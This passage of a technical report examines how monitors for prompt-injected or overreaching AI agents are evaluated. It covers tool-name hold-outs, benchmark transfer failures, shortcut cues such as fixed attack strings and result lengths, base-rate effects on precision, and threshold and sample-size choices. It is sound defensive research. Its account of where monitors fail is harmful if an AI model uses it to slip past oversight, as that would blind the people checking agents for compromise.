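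Splitting a dataset by task can leave coverage at 100%. This happens in AgentDrift because Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave all the tasks in a domain the same tools. AgentDrift's five domains share no tools, so holding out a domain reduces coverage to zero. Coverage was also low, at 17%, in the AgentDojo test where Demirkiran and Ernstberger's lookup table of tool names failed.

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors that read different parts of a finished session:

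- The behavioral model is a logistic regression on ten features that don't name tools, such as the number of steps and the length of tool results.
- The combined model adds a count of calls to each tool seen in training.
- The recurrent network reads the tool names in order, along with the behavioral features.
- The step-embedding model converts each step's tool name, arguments and result into an embedding and reads the sequence of embeddings.
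- The text model is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in all the steps, including any injected text.

Researchers fixed the thresholds on the training data, then replaced a random share of the tool names in AgentDrift's standard test with a marker for an unknown tool. This lowered coverage without changing the tasks, domains or behavior.

| Detector | AUROC, 100% coverage | AUROC, no coverage | False-positive rate, 100% coverage | False-positive rate, no coverage |
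|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

A developer who used the standard test to choose among these three models would pick the recurrent network, which is the worst of them when every tool is new. The ranking changed well before every tool was new. At 78% coverage, the combined model scored 0.853 and still led the behavioral model, but at 48% it scored 0.825 and the two were tied. The recurrent network fell behind the combined model in the same range. Replacing half the tools on an agent platform could therefore change which monitor performs best.

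### An input that training never reached

The combined model's score for a session, before conversion to a probability, is a weighted sum of its behavioral features and its tool counts. If all the tools are new, every tool count is zero. After the model rescales the counts, they become the same list of numbers, *c*, for every session, so that

score = *w_B* · *z_B* + (*w_A* · *c* + *b*)

where *z_B* contains the session's behavioral features, *w_B* and *w_A* are the weights for behavior and tools, and *b* is a constant. Everything in the brackets is now constant too.

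When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole domains, the constant tool term *w_A* · *c* came to between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by roughly five to seven. Only 11% to 15% of training sessions had a tool term that high. The constant raises the scores of safe and attacked sessions alike, so false alarms increase. It can't change how sessions rank against each other, which now depends only on the behavioral weights. But the model learned those weights together with the tool counts, and on their own they rank sessions worse than the weights of a model trained without tool counts.

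The recurrent network has a similar fault. It represents each tool by a list of numbers learned during training, and all unknown tools share one list. No training session contained an unknown tool, so that list never got useful values. In held-out domains, this raised the average score of safe sessions by 6.5 on the same log-odds scale.

Abbasi and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance with dropout, which hides some inputs at random during training. They replaced each tool name with the unknown marker 20% of the time, so the network had to learn to work without it. With dropout, the recurrent network's AUROC was 0.943 at full coverage and 0.794 at zero coverage, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. For the combined model, they added a second copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero. The combined model then performed almost as well as the behavioral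 model in held-out domains.

Dropout kept the recurrent network from falling behind the combined model, but the network still wasn't the best choice for new tools. With no coverage, the simple behavioral model scored higher than the network, at 0.830, as it did in all five held-out domains.

A language model can read a tool name it has never seen, so it has no untrained input of this kind. But it still depends on the name being informative. When Abbasi and colleagues masked every tool name, the AUROC of AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompted monitor, fell from 0.856 to 0.765 on AgentDrift. A company whose internal tools have names like "svc_041" should test its monitor on those names or give the monitor the tool descriptions.

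### Holding out a whole domain

The recurrent network had AUROCs of 0.915 to 0.966 on the five AgentDrift domains when its training data included them, but only 0.639 to 0.736 when it didn't. The behavioral model's scores barely changed. Its AUROCs on the held-out domains were 0.792 to 0.896, and it ranked first of the three models in every one.

Its success may not extend beyond AgentDrift, because it depended mostly on the length of tool results. Without the two length features, its score fell by 0.112 to 0.221 in every held-out domain. In AgentDrift, even the benign steps of attacked sessions have short results, which suggests that the length difference comes from the program that generated the data. In AgentDojo, compromised sessions have slightly longer results on average. Holding out a domain changes the tools and subject matter but not the program, so any pattern the program introduces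 appears in both the training and test data.

The reversals may be partly specific to AgentDrift, which is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined model did not consistently perform worse than the behavioral one.

Other AgentDojo results do show the best monitor changing under a milder shift. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, trained monitors to predict whether an agent that had read an injection would obey it. All the training attacks used one template in the simulated office. In cross-validation on those cases, a logistic regression on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.853, and a simpler probe, which compares a case's activations with the average for each class, had 0.763. On four other attack templates, the logistic regression fell to 0.572 and the simpler probe stayed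 at 0.756. In the travel environment, the logistic regression scored 0.684 and the simpler probe scored 0.837.

These tests contained only 33 and 15 unsafe cases, so the exact scores are uncertain. Because Sinha chose the simpler probe as the main monitor after seeing these results, the probe's lead also needs confirmation on new data. The large fall in the logistic regression's scores is still a good reason not to choose a monitor by cross-validation alone.

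### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

In their hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. A low score could mean that a detector had learned something specific to AgentDrift, or that it couldn't separate the classes in AgentDojo from the inputs it was given, whatever its training data. To distinguish these explanations, they added a within-target control, in which they trained each detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested it on others.

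| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. At its AgentDrift threshold, the combined model flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of compromised ones. But all five detectors could learn at least some of the difference between benign and compromised runs when trained on AgentDojo.

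The step-embedding model most clearly shows the risk of relying on a mild hold-out. It copies the design from *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which reported an F1 of 0.983 on unseen AgentDrift tasks. Abbasi and colleagues' version had an F1 of 0.973 on the same split and AUROCs of at least 0.904 in held-out domains, but it was useless on AgentDojo.

New tools can't be the only cause. Tool coverage was just 7.5%, but the step-embedding and text models had still worked with zero coverage when the researchers held out domains within AgentDrift. Moving to AgentDojo also changed the generator, the way attackers write injections and the definition of a compromised session. The study tested one pair of benchmarks in one direction, so it can't determine which of these changes made performance worse.

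As a control, Abbasi and colleagues counted a detector's failure as a transfer failure only if the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.80 within AgentDojo. The recurrent, step-embedding and text models met this threshold, the behavioral model did not, and the combined model missed it by 0.003. The researchers completed this rule after they knew the results, so the combined model's result is best treated as borderline.

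A high score in the control may also come from a shortcut. Five fixed attack strings appear in 99.6% of the compromised AgentDojo runs and in none of the benign ones. A rule that only checks for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998, slightly better than the text model's 0.996. The strings also appear in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so they show that someone attempted an injection but not whether the agent obeyed it.

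AgentDrift has a similar weakness. The text model's AUROC on AgentDrift's standard test was 0.999, largely because each category of trajectory has its own template. The word "2026" occurs in 74% of benign training trajectories but only 5% of attacked ones. Removing the digits, names and invented details barely changed the score, so the cue is spread over many words. A text model that learns these templates learns nothing about AgentDojo's attack strings, so it can score almost perfectly on either benchmark and still fail to transfer to the other.

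Monitors transfer more easily between similar datasets. *DRAFT* (2026) trained language models to judge whole trajectories and reports that a judge fine-tuned on the AuraGen dataset in the ordinary way gave nearly every trajectory in another dataset, ASSEBench, the same verdict. A judge trained on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge, but those two datasets contain very similar trajectories and risks. A developer could truthfully report the second test as a result on a new benchmark, although it is weak evidence of how the judge would perform on less similar data.

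### What carried over

AlignmentCheck wasn't trained on either benchmark and had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, at least 0.41 above every detector trained on AgentDrift. It isn't given the tool results, so it can't use the attack strings or the length of the results. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, which is probably closer than those cues to what makes a session compromised. The comparison may not be entirely fair, though, because Meta had already used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck's prompt.

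Results from another kind of detector suggest that familiarity with AgentDojo isn't necessary. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested programs that screen tool results for injections before the agent reads them, rather than judging its actions. Two were general-purpose language models given the user's request and one tool result. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on data that ends six months before AgentDojo's release. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 55% of AgentDojo's injections and 78% of those that Liu added to τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a retailer and an airline.

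The same model caught only 8% of the injections in BIPIA. Many of those are meant to change the answer, for instance to one written in code, rather than to cause a harmful action, and Liu's prompt was about actions. Liu tried only one prompt, so the model might have caught more with a better one. A monitor without task-specific training doesn't learn one benchmark's quirks, but its prompt can still be too narrow for new attacks.

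Liu tested 15 released detectors and used Kendall's τ to measure how well their ranking on one benchmark predicted their ranking on another. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. A sample of 15 could miss a moderate relation, but some detectors' results changed greatly between benchmarks. PIGuard, for example, caught 95% of injections on BIPIA and 2% on AgentDojo. With the right kind of training data, a detector can still do well on unfamiliar benchmarks. Horizon-Labs caught 82% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, although Liu's search of its training sources found no attack text from either test.

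Liu attributes this to the form of the training data. PIGuard was trained on complete BIPIA emails and tables, while Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. A comparison within τ-bench supports the explanation. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks from its training data and 56% of the others. Only nine attacks were new to it, so the comparison is rough, but training on an attack's wording gave no visible advantage.

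Form also includes whether the monitor judges whole trajectories or single steps. *StepGuard* reports that AgentDoG has a higher average F1 on whole trajectories than the general-purpose model it was built from, but a lower one on single steps. Training on trajectories is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will do well at blocking individual calls.

### Why thresholds fail when ranking survives

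A new domain can raise or lower all of a monitor's scores, which makes the old threshold unsuitable but doesn't change the ranking. In held-out AgentDrift domains, the step-embedding model still ranked sessions well, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.959. But in three of them, its average score for safe sessions was 5.2 to 7.4 higher on the log-odds scale than in training, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, its recall fell from 80% to 34.5% and 62%. The model has no untrained input, so dropout on tool names would not have prevented this.

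Fomin's probes had the same problem. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 on two of the held-out datasets and 0.73 on another, so no single threshold suited them all.

Prompted monitors can also have very different false-alarm rates on different datasets. AlignmentCheck has a built-in rule that flags a session if it flags any step. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of benign AgentDojo runs but 31% of AgentDrift's safe sessions. AgentDrift's safe sessions include many hard negatives, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a team that had tested only on AgentDojo might get far more false alarms than it expected.

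Monitors' ranking by false-positive rate may be more stable than the rates themselves. Among Liu's detectors, the ranking was similar on AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, but individual rates changed a great deal. Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46%, while that of Meta's first Prompt Guard fell from 32% to 5%. Ordinary text was a poor substitute for tool results for measuring false positives. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench.

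A team can try to reset the threshold without labels by choosing the value that produces the old alert rate on new traffic. Abbasi and colleagues tested this with 200 unlabeled sessions from each held-out domain. It reduced the combined model's average false-positive rate from above 50% to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed that only 2% of sessions were attacks, the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. Resetting the threshold controls the number of alerts but doesn't change how the monitor ranks sessions. If the monitor ranks attacks poorly, the team needs a different monitor or labeled attacks from the new setting.

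### Choosing the hold-out

Tool coverage, the share of recent calls that use tools from the monitor's training data, is a useful starting point because a company can calculate it from its own logs without labeling anything. If coverage is 70%, a test at 100% is too easy and a test at 0% is too harsh. The company can hold out enough tools from training that about 70% of test calls use tools from the training data, and hold out more to allow for future changes.

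For each hold-out, developers should fix the threshold in advance and report recall and the false-positive rate alongside AUROC. They should also report results for each held-out domain or dataset separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. The table matches common claims about deployment to the hold-outs that test them.

| Claim | What to hold out | What to check as well |
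|---|---|---|
| The monitor can handle new tasks with familiar tools | All runs of some tasks | Tool coverage, which should stay high |
| It can recognize new attacks | Some attack types, goals and templates | Near-copies of the test attacks in training |
| It can cope with new tools | Some tools, at several levels of coverage | A model that uses no tool names |
| It will work in another department | A whole domain with its tools | Habits of the data generator that all domains share |
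| It will work on another organization's agents | Whole datasets built by other people | A within-target control and a simple text model |
| Its false-alarm rate will stay the same | Safe sessions from the new agents | The false-positive rate at the old threshold |

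## Rare harms, false alarms and the choice of threshold

Most of a monitor's alerts can be false in deployment even if its recall and false-positive rate are the same as in testing. Test sets are often about half unsafe, but unsafe actions are probably much rarer in real traffic, so safe actions flagged by mistake can outnumber the unsafe ones caught.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a monitor audits *N* sessions and a share π of them, the prevalence, are unsafe. It correctly flags *N* × π × recall sessions and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − π) × false-positive rate. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

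precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

If 10 of 10,000 sessions are unsafe, a monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate catches nine of the unsafe sessions and wrongly flags about 200 of the 9,990 safe ones, so its precision is 4.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions, the same monitor's precision would be 98%.

Improving recall would barely raise the monitor's precision. Even if it caught all ten unsafe sessions, precision would be only 4.8%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 8.3%. For half its alerts to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 1,100 safe sessions.

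Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, a detector with 70% recall would still have 58% real alarms, so the false-positive rate is the limiting factor.

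Axelsson expected staff to lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. That estimate came from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because no one had run similar experiments on security staff. Some security teams work with much worse ratios. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to 13, were true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that failed, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. A team should therefore decide which of these count as false alarms before it calculates precision.

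In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured how wrong a precision estimate can be when it is applied to a setting with a different prevalence. Their detector looked for economic announcements by flagging sudden moves in stock-futures prices. Its precision was 100% on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings and 91% on the first Friday of each month, when US employment figures usually come out. Averaging the two gives an expected precision of about 95.5% elsewhere, but precision was only 18.3% on a third set of dates, a tenth of which had an announcement.

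The formula predicted 17.7%, using the recall and prevalence measured on those dates and a false-positive rate of 36% calculated from the detector's design. The Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed the high false-positive rate, because every one of them had an announcement. Similarly, a test set with few safe cases gives little evidence about the false-positive rate.

### Agent monitors at a 2% attack rate

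Abbasi and colleagues applied the formula to their AgentDrift detectors. Their combined model, which uses tool counts and behavioral features, had an AUROC of 0.879. About half of the test sessions were attacks, and the published rates imply that 80% of its alerts in the test were correct. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.4%. The 2% rate is an assumption, so precision at several attack rates is more useful than a single figure.

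The recurrent network's AUROC was 0.936, only somewhat higher than the combined model's, but it would raise far fewer alerts. At a 2% attack rate, it would raise 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with a precision of 24%, while the combined model would raise 203. The recurrent network would also miss more attacks, with a recall of 68% compared with 77% for the combined model.

Precision also depends on the mix of safe sessions. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of the safe test sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would have been 11.7% with no hard negatives and 3.9% if all the safe sessions had been hard negatives. A developer could therefore triple the reported precision by changing only which safe sessions are in the test.

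Failed attacks can also change the result. The combined model flagged 21.8% of them, so an agent that receives many unsuccessful injections will generate more alerts than one that receives few.

The table gives results for AlignmentCheck's built-in rule, which flags a session if any step in it is flagged. Precision is calculated for a 2% attack rate.

| Underlying model | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision (95% interval) |
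|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 9.6% (7.1% to 14.1%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7.3% (6.5% to 8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32.0% (20.3% to 59.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5.4% (4.9% to 6.0%) |

The two versions had almost the same AUROC on AgentDojo, but the Claude version's precision was more than three times as high. On AgentDrift, the Claude version was less precise. The interval for the Claude version's best result is wide because the result is based on about 15 false alarms among 392 benign runs. Some of those false alarms were Claude refusing to answer, which the rule counts as a flag. Without the refusals, the false-positive rate would fall from 3.8% to 2.8%.

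Balanced accuracy can hide a similar difference, because it gives recall and the false-positive rate equal weight. On the AgentDojo steps in TS-Bench, *ToolRosetta* reports balanced accuracies of 0.983 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.978 for StepGuard. If one step in 100 were unsafe, the published error rates imply a precision of roughly 50% for Gemini and 20% for StepGuard. On the AgentHarm steps, Gemini's false-positive rate was 17%, compared with 1% on AgentDojo, and the same calculation gives a precision of about 5%.

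### Average precision at a stated prevalence

Precision at one threshold is useful once a team has chosen the threshold. Before that, prevalence-weighted average precision can summarize how a monitor would do at all its thresholds for a given prevalence. Starting with the highest score, the evaluator lowers the threshold one distinct score at a time, to θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and calculates

average precision at π = Σ [recall(θₖ) − recall(θₖ₋₁)] × precision(θₖ, π)

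where recall(θ₀) is 0. Each precision counts in proportion to the extra attacks that the monitor catches at that threshold.

Suppose a monitor catches half the attacks with no false alarms at its first threshold, and all of them with a 10% false-positive rate at its second. If half the cases are attacks, precision is 100% at the first threshold and 91% at the second, so average precision is 0.95. If only 2% of cases are attacks, precision at the second threshold falls to 17% and average precision falls to 0.58. At that attack rate, a monitor that scored cases at random would have an average precision of about 0.02.

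An evaluator could also discard attacks from the test set until they made up only 2% of it, but that wastes data. When Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, the 95% interval for the combined model was about two and a half times as wide.

Average precision can rank monitors differently from AUROC. On AgentDrift, the Llama version of AlignmentCheck had a higher AUROC than the simple behavioral model (0.856 against 0.830) but a lower average precision at a 2% attack rate (0.089 against 0.152). At a threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, however, AlignmentCheck had the higher precision, 8.3% against 5.4%. The behavioral model must therefore have been more precise at some higher thresholds, where both monitors catch fewer attacks. It might suit a team that can examine only a few of the most suspicious sessions, while AlignmentCheck would suit a team that needs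 to catch most attacks.

Both the precision formula and this average assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same as attacks become rarer. This assumption fails if whatever makes attacks rarer also changes the mix of attacks. Suppose half of all hijackings are crude and half are subtle, and a monitor catches 95% of the crude ones and 50% of the subtle ones, for a recall of 72.5%. A new agent model then resists nine tenths of the crude attacks but none of the subtle ones. Prevalence falls by 45%, and recall falls to 54% because most of the remaining attacks are subtle. An evaluator who changed only π in the formula would overestimate both recall and precision.

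The assumption also fails if the safe traffic changes. For instance, a company might start using its agents for more sensitive work that resembles attacks, or new tools might shift the monitor's scores. If an evaluation reports error rates separately for each kind of attack and safe case, readers can adjust for changes in how common each kind is, but not for changes in the scores within a kind.

### Steps, interactions and sessions

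A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, a monitor with this rate would wrongly flag at least one call in 33% of safe sessions with 100 calls (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), not counting calls that the software exempts from monitoring.

Errors within a session are probably not independent. If the monitor misunderstands what the user authorized, it may flag every call that relies on that authorization. The same number of false alarms would then fall in fewer sessions than if errors were independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold for any form of dependence. If each of *n* steps has a false-positive rate of *p*, the share of safe sessions with at least one false alarm lies between *p* and *np* (or 1, if *np* exceeds 1). For 100 steps at 0.4%, the range is 0.4%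 to 40%. The step rate alone can't narrow this range, so evaluators have to measure the false-alarm rate over whole sessions.

One figure from real use falls within that range. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. This figure and the 0.4% can't be used to estimate how strongly errors cluster, because the 10% combines correct and incorrect blocks, the length of the sessions is unknown, and Anthropic had changed the monitor since measuring the 0.4%.

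The choice of unit also affects recall at a given false-positive rate. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used LinuxArena data to examine a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest sessions, it caught 43% of attacks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest steps, it caught at least one step in 79% of attacks. The second threshold is much looser, because honest sessions averaged 62 steps and, if errors were independent, about 47% of those sessions would be flagged. The two calculations used slightly different sets of attacks, 70 and 74, but that can't explain the gap. A report of "79% recall at a 1% false-positive rate" would be accurate but would mislead many readers.

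Averages also depend on whether they are taken over steps or sessions, because long sessions contribute more steps. TS-Bench's AgentHarm steps come from 197 interactions, which are groups of steps recorded under one ID. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps and the 125 benign ones average 1.7, so harmful interactions make up 37% of the interactions but 72% of the steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated TS-Guard's scores with every interaction weighted equally.

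| Measure | Equal weight for steps | Equal weight for interactions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of TS-Guard | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| Balanced accuracy of TS-Guard | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.836 | 0.535 |

TS-Guard's verdicts were the same in both columns. Its F1 fell because F1 depends on prevalence:

F1 = 2π × recall / (π + π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

On these steps, TS-Guard has a recall of about 98% and a false-positive rate of about 48%. With those rates fixed, lowering the prevalence π from 72% to 37% reduces F1 from 0.90 to 0.70, which accounts for the whole drop. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, and it rose slightly because steps from long interactions counted for less.

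TS-Guard's F1 is lower when interactions are weighted equally than when steps are, but the lower score is more impressive. It is 0.18 above the F1 of a rule that flags everything, while the higher score is only 0.07 above. An F1 score should always be compared with that of such a rule. In *PreAct-Bench*, where half the trajectories are unethical, the smallest Qwen3 model had an F1 of 0.667 in all five domains, the same as it would get by flagging every trajectory.

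The right weighting depends on the purpose. Weighting steps equally suits an estimate of how many calls a monitor will wrongly block, while weighting interactions equally suits a claim about how many tasks it will handle correctly. If reviewers open one case per session no matter how many steps the monitor flags, their workload should be measured in sessions.

### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If people review the alerts, their time sets a limit. The expected number of alerts at threshold θ is

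alerts = *N* × [π × recall(θ) + (1 − π) × false-positive rate(θ)]

Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 sessions a day, 10 of them unsafe, and reviewers can check 50 alerts a day. If the monitor catches seven of the ten, reviewers have time for only 43 false alarms, so the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.43%. The developer should then measure the monitor's recall at that rate.

AUROC is a poor guide to recall at a low false-positive rate. If 5% of safe cases score above every unsafe case and the other 95% score below every unsafe case, AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that allows a 5% false-positive rate catches no unsafe cases. Gao tested a probe that uses a language model's activations to predict whether an agent will obey an injected instruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate it caught none of 38 unsafe cases.

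Part of this gap arises because Gao calculated the AUROC on single attempts at a task but applied the threshold to cases of up to ten attempts, in which any flagged safe attempt counted as a false alarm. This raises the threshold. A user who runs each task once would face a different trade-off, but a high AUROC would still not guarantee useful recall.

For a monitor that blocks actions without human review, the costs of its errors matter more than review time. The expected cost per action is

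cost = π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × cost of a false block

Used alone, the cautious first pass of Anthropic's two-pass monitor would block 8.5% of safe calls and miss 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second pass reduces false blocks to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. Using only the first pass would therefore catch about ten more of every 100 overreaching calls and block about eight more of every 100 safe ones. If one call in 1,000 overreaches, dropping the second pass is worthwhile only when a miss does at least 780 times as much harm as a false block.

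A ratio of 780 is plausible for some actions. In Claude Code, a false block usually leads to one retry, while a miss could destroy a production database. The same ratio is much too high for a command that deletes a scratch file. A team could set different thresholds for different types of action, but it would need validation cases for each type. The estimate of 780 is rough, because it depends on a difference in miss rates that corresponds to only about five of the 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's test.

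When true and false alarms have similar scores, raising the threshold removes many of both, so the developer needs a better monitor or a second check that uses different information. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined four combinations of monitor and dataset, in which 39% to 58% of alarms were on safe trajectories, and true and false alarms often had similar scores.

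Developers should choose the threshold on validation data and leave a safety margin, because a threshold that exactly meets the false-alarm budget on that data may exceed it on new cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to set the margin. Both count a safe sequence as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, so they automatically account for dependence between steps.

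The first method limits the average false-positive rate over many repetitions of the procedure. With *n* safe validation sessions and a budget of ε, it allows *k* false alarms as long as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 safe sessions and a false alarm budget of 1%, the developer can choose the lowest threshold that produces no more than nine false alarms. This meets the budget on average over many repetitions, but a single threshold chosen this way may exceed it. The second method requires 95% confidence that the chosen threshold itself meets the budget, and Gao's version allows only four false alarms in the same 1,000 sessions. The stricter threshold catches fewer attacks, but it makes more sense for a team that will set the threshold only once.

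Both guarantees require validation sessions that resemble future ones. Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm budget flagged 19% to 20% of safe cases in a test with new user tasks, a result that chance alone would rarely produce.

A monitor with only a few possible scores may be unable to raise any alerts without exceeding its false-alarm budget. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sorts unfinished agent sessions into risk levels to give early warning of failure. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alerts, because so many successful sessions had reached the highest risk level that alerting at that level alone would have exceeded the budget. In its clearest success, the system caught 84% of failures with a false-positive rate of 8.8%. A monitor that answers only yes or no may have the same problem when the budget is small, unless its developers use the probability of the answer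 as a score.

### How many unsafe cases a claimed miss rate needs

If a monitor's true miss rate is *r*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent unsafe cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the miss rate with 95% confidence:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A monitor that catches all 100 attacks in a test could still have a miss rate of 3%. If Anthropic's monitor had caught all 52 overreaching actions, it could still have had a miss rate of 5.6%.

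The table shows how many independent unsafe cases a test needs to support a claimed miss rate with 95% confidence. That number grows quickly if the monitor misses even one or two cases.

| Claimed miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a good monitor can fail such a small test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of no misses in 299 cases. A test with 1,049 cases can allow five misses and still support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, and the same monitor would pass it about 57% of the time. Developers should choose the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough.

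The assumption that test cases are independent is usually the weakest part of the claim. Suppose 300 attacks come from 30 templates, and the monitor always gives the same verdict on attacks from the same template. The test then has only 30 independent cases, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate, instead of 1%. The bound also covers only the kinds of attack in the test, so the monitor could still miss every attack of a kind that nobody included.

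The same calculation applies to false alarms. One of Gao's experiments had 23 independent safe validation cases, fewer than the 29 needed to support a claim that the false-positive rate is even as low as 10%, so no threshold could meet the required confidence. Gao's procedure therefore switched the monitor off. It then raised no false alarms, but only because it was off, so that result shouldn't count as a success.

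When harms are rare, supporting a claim about precision can require more safe cases than most benchmarks contain. The text model that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift flagged none of 825 safe test sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. With that false-positive rate, its precision would be at least 77% at a 2% attack rate but could be as low as about 16% at a 0.1% attack rate. To show that at least half its alerts would be correct at a 0.1% attack rate, a monitor with 90% recall would need to process about 3,300 independent safe sessions without a false alarm.

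## Testing forward in time

Even a test with thousands of independent sessions covers only the period those sessions come from. A company relies on the result later, when its agents, tools and attackers may have changed. In a time-ordered test, the developer builds the monitor from older cases and scores it on newer ones. This tests the monitor on changes that really happened, while holding out a tool or a dataset only imitates changes the developer has thought of.

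### What changes after a test

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change over time. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for labeling them stays the same. In label shift, the share of each class changes. For a monitor, this means unsafe actions become more or less common. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes. These changes often happen together.

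| What changes | Inputs | Prevalence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | Yes | Often | No |
| The agent's tools | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Users' tasks | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Attacks | Yes | Often | No |
| The company's policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model inside the monitor | No | No | No |

A new agent model makes different calls and may resist injections that worked on the old one, which would make unsafe actions rarer. A tool update can change the correct label for a call, for example if "delete" used to erase files and now moves them to a recoverable bin. If a company starts forbidding its agents to email customers directly, emails that used to be safe become unsafe, even if the agents' calls don't change.

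Replacing the model inside the monitor leaves the traffic as it was but can change the verdicts.

### The TESSERACT rules

Malware researchers had to deal with time early, because new families of malware keep appearing and a random split rarely tests a detector on one. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training case is older than every test case.
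2. Within each test period, the safe and malicious cases come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious cases in the test matches their share in the wild.

They applied the rules to two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. In the time-ordered test, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. The table gives F1 scores.

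| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Safe and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Mixing periods inflates the score because a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones. If the malware is older than the safe apps, any programming function that Android introduced later becomes a sign of a safe app. An agent benchmark would have the same problem if it combined a company's latest safe sessions with attacks recorded on models from 2024.

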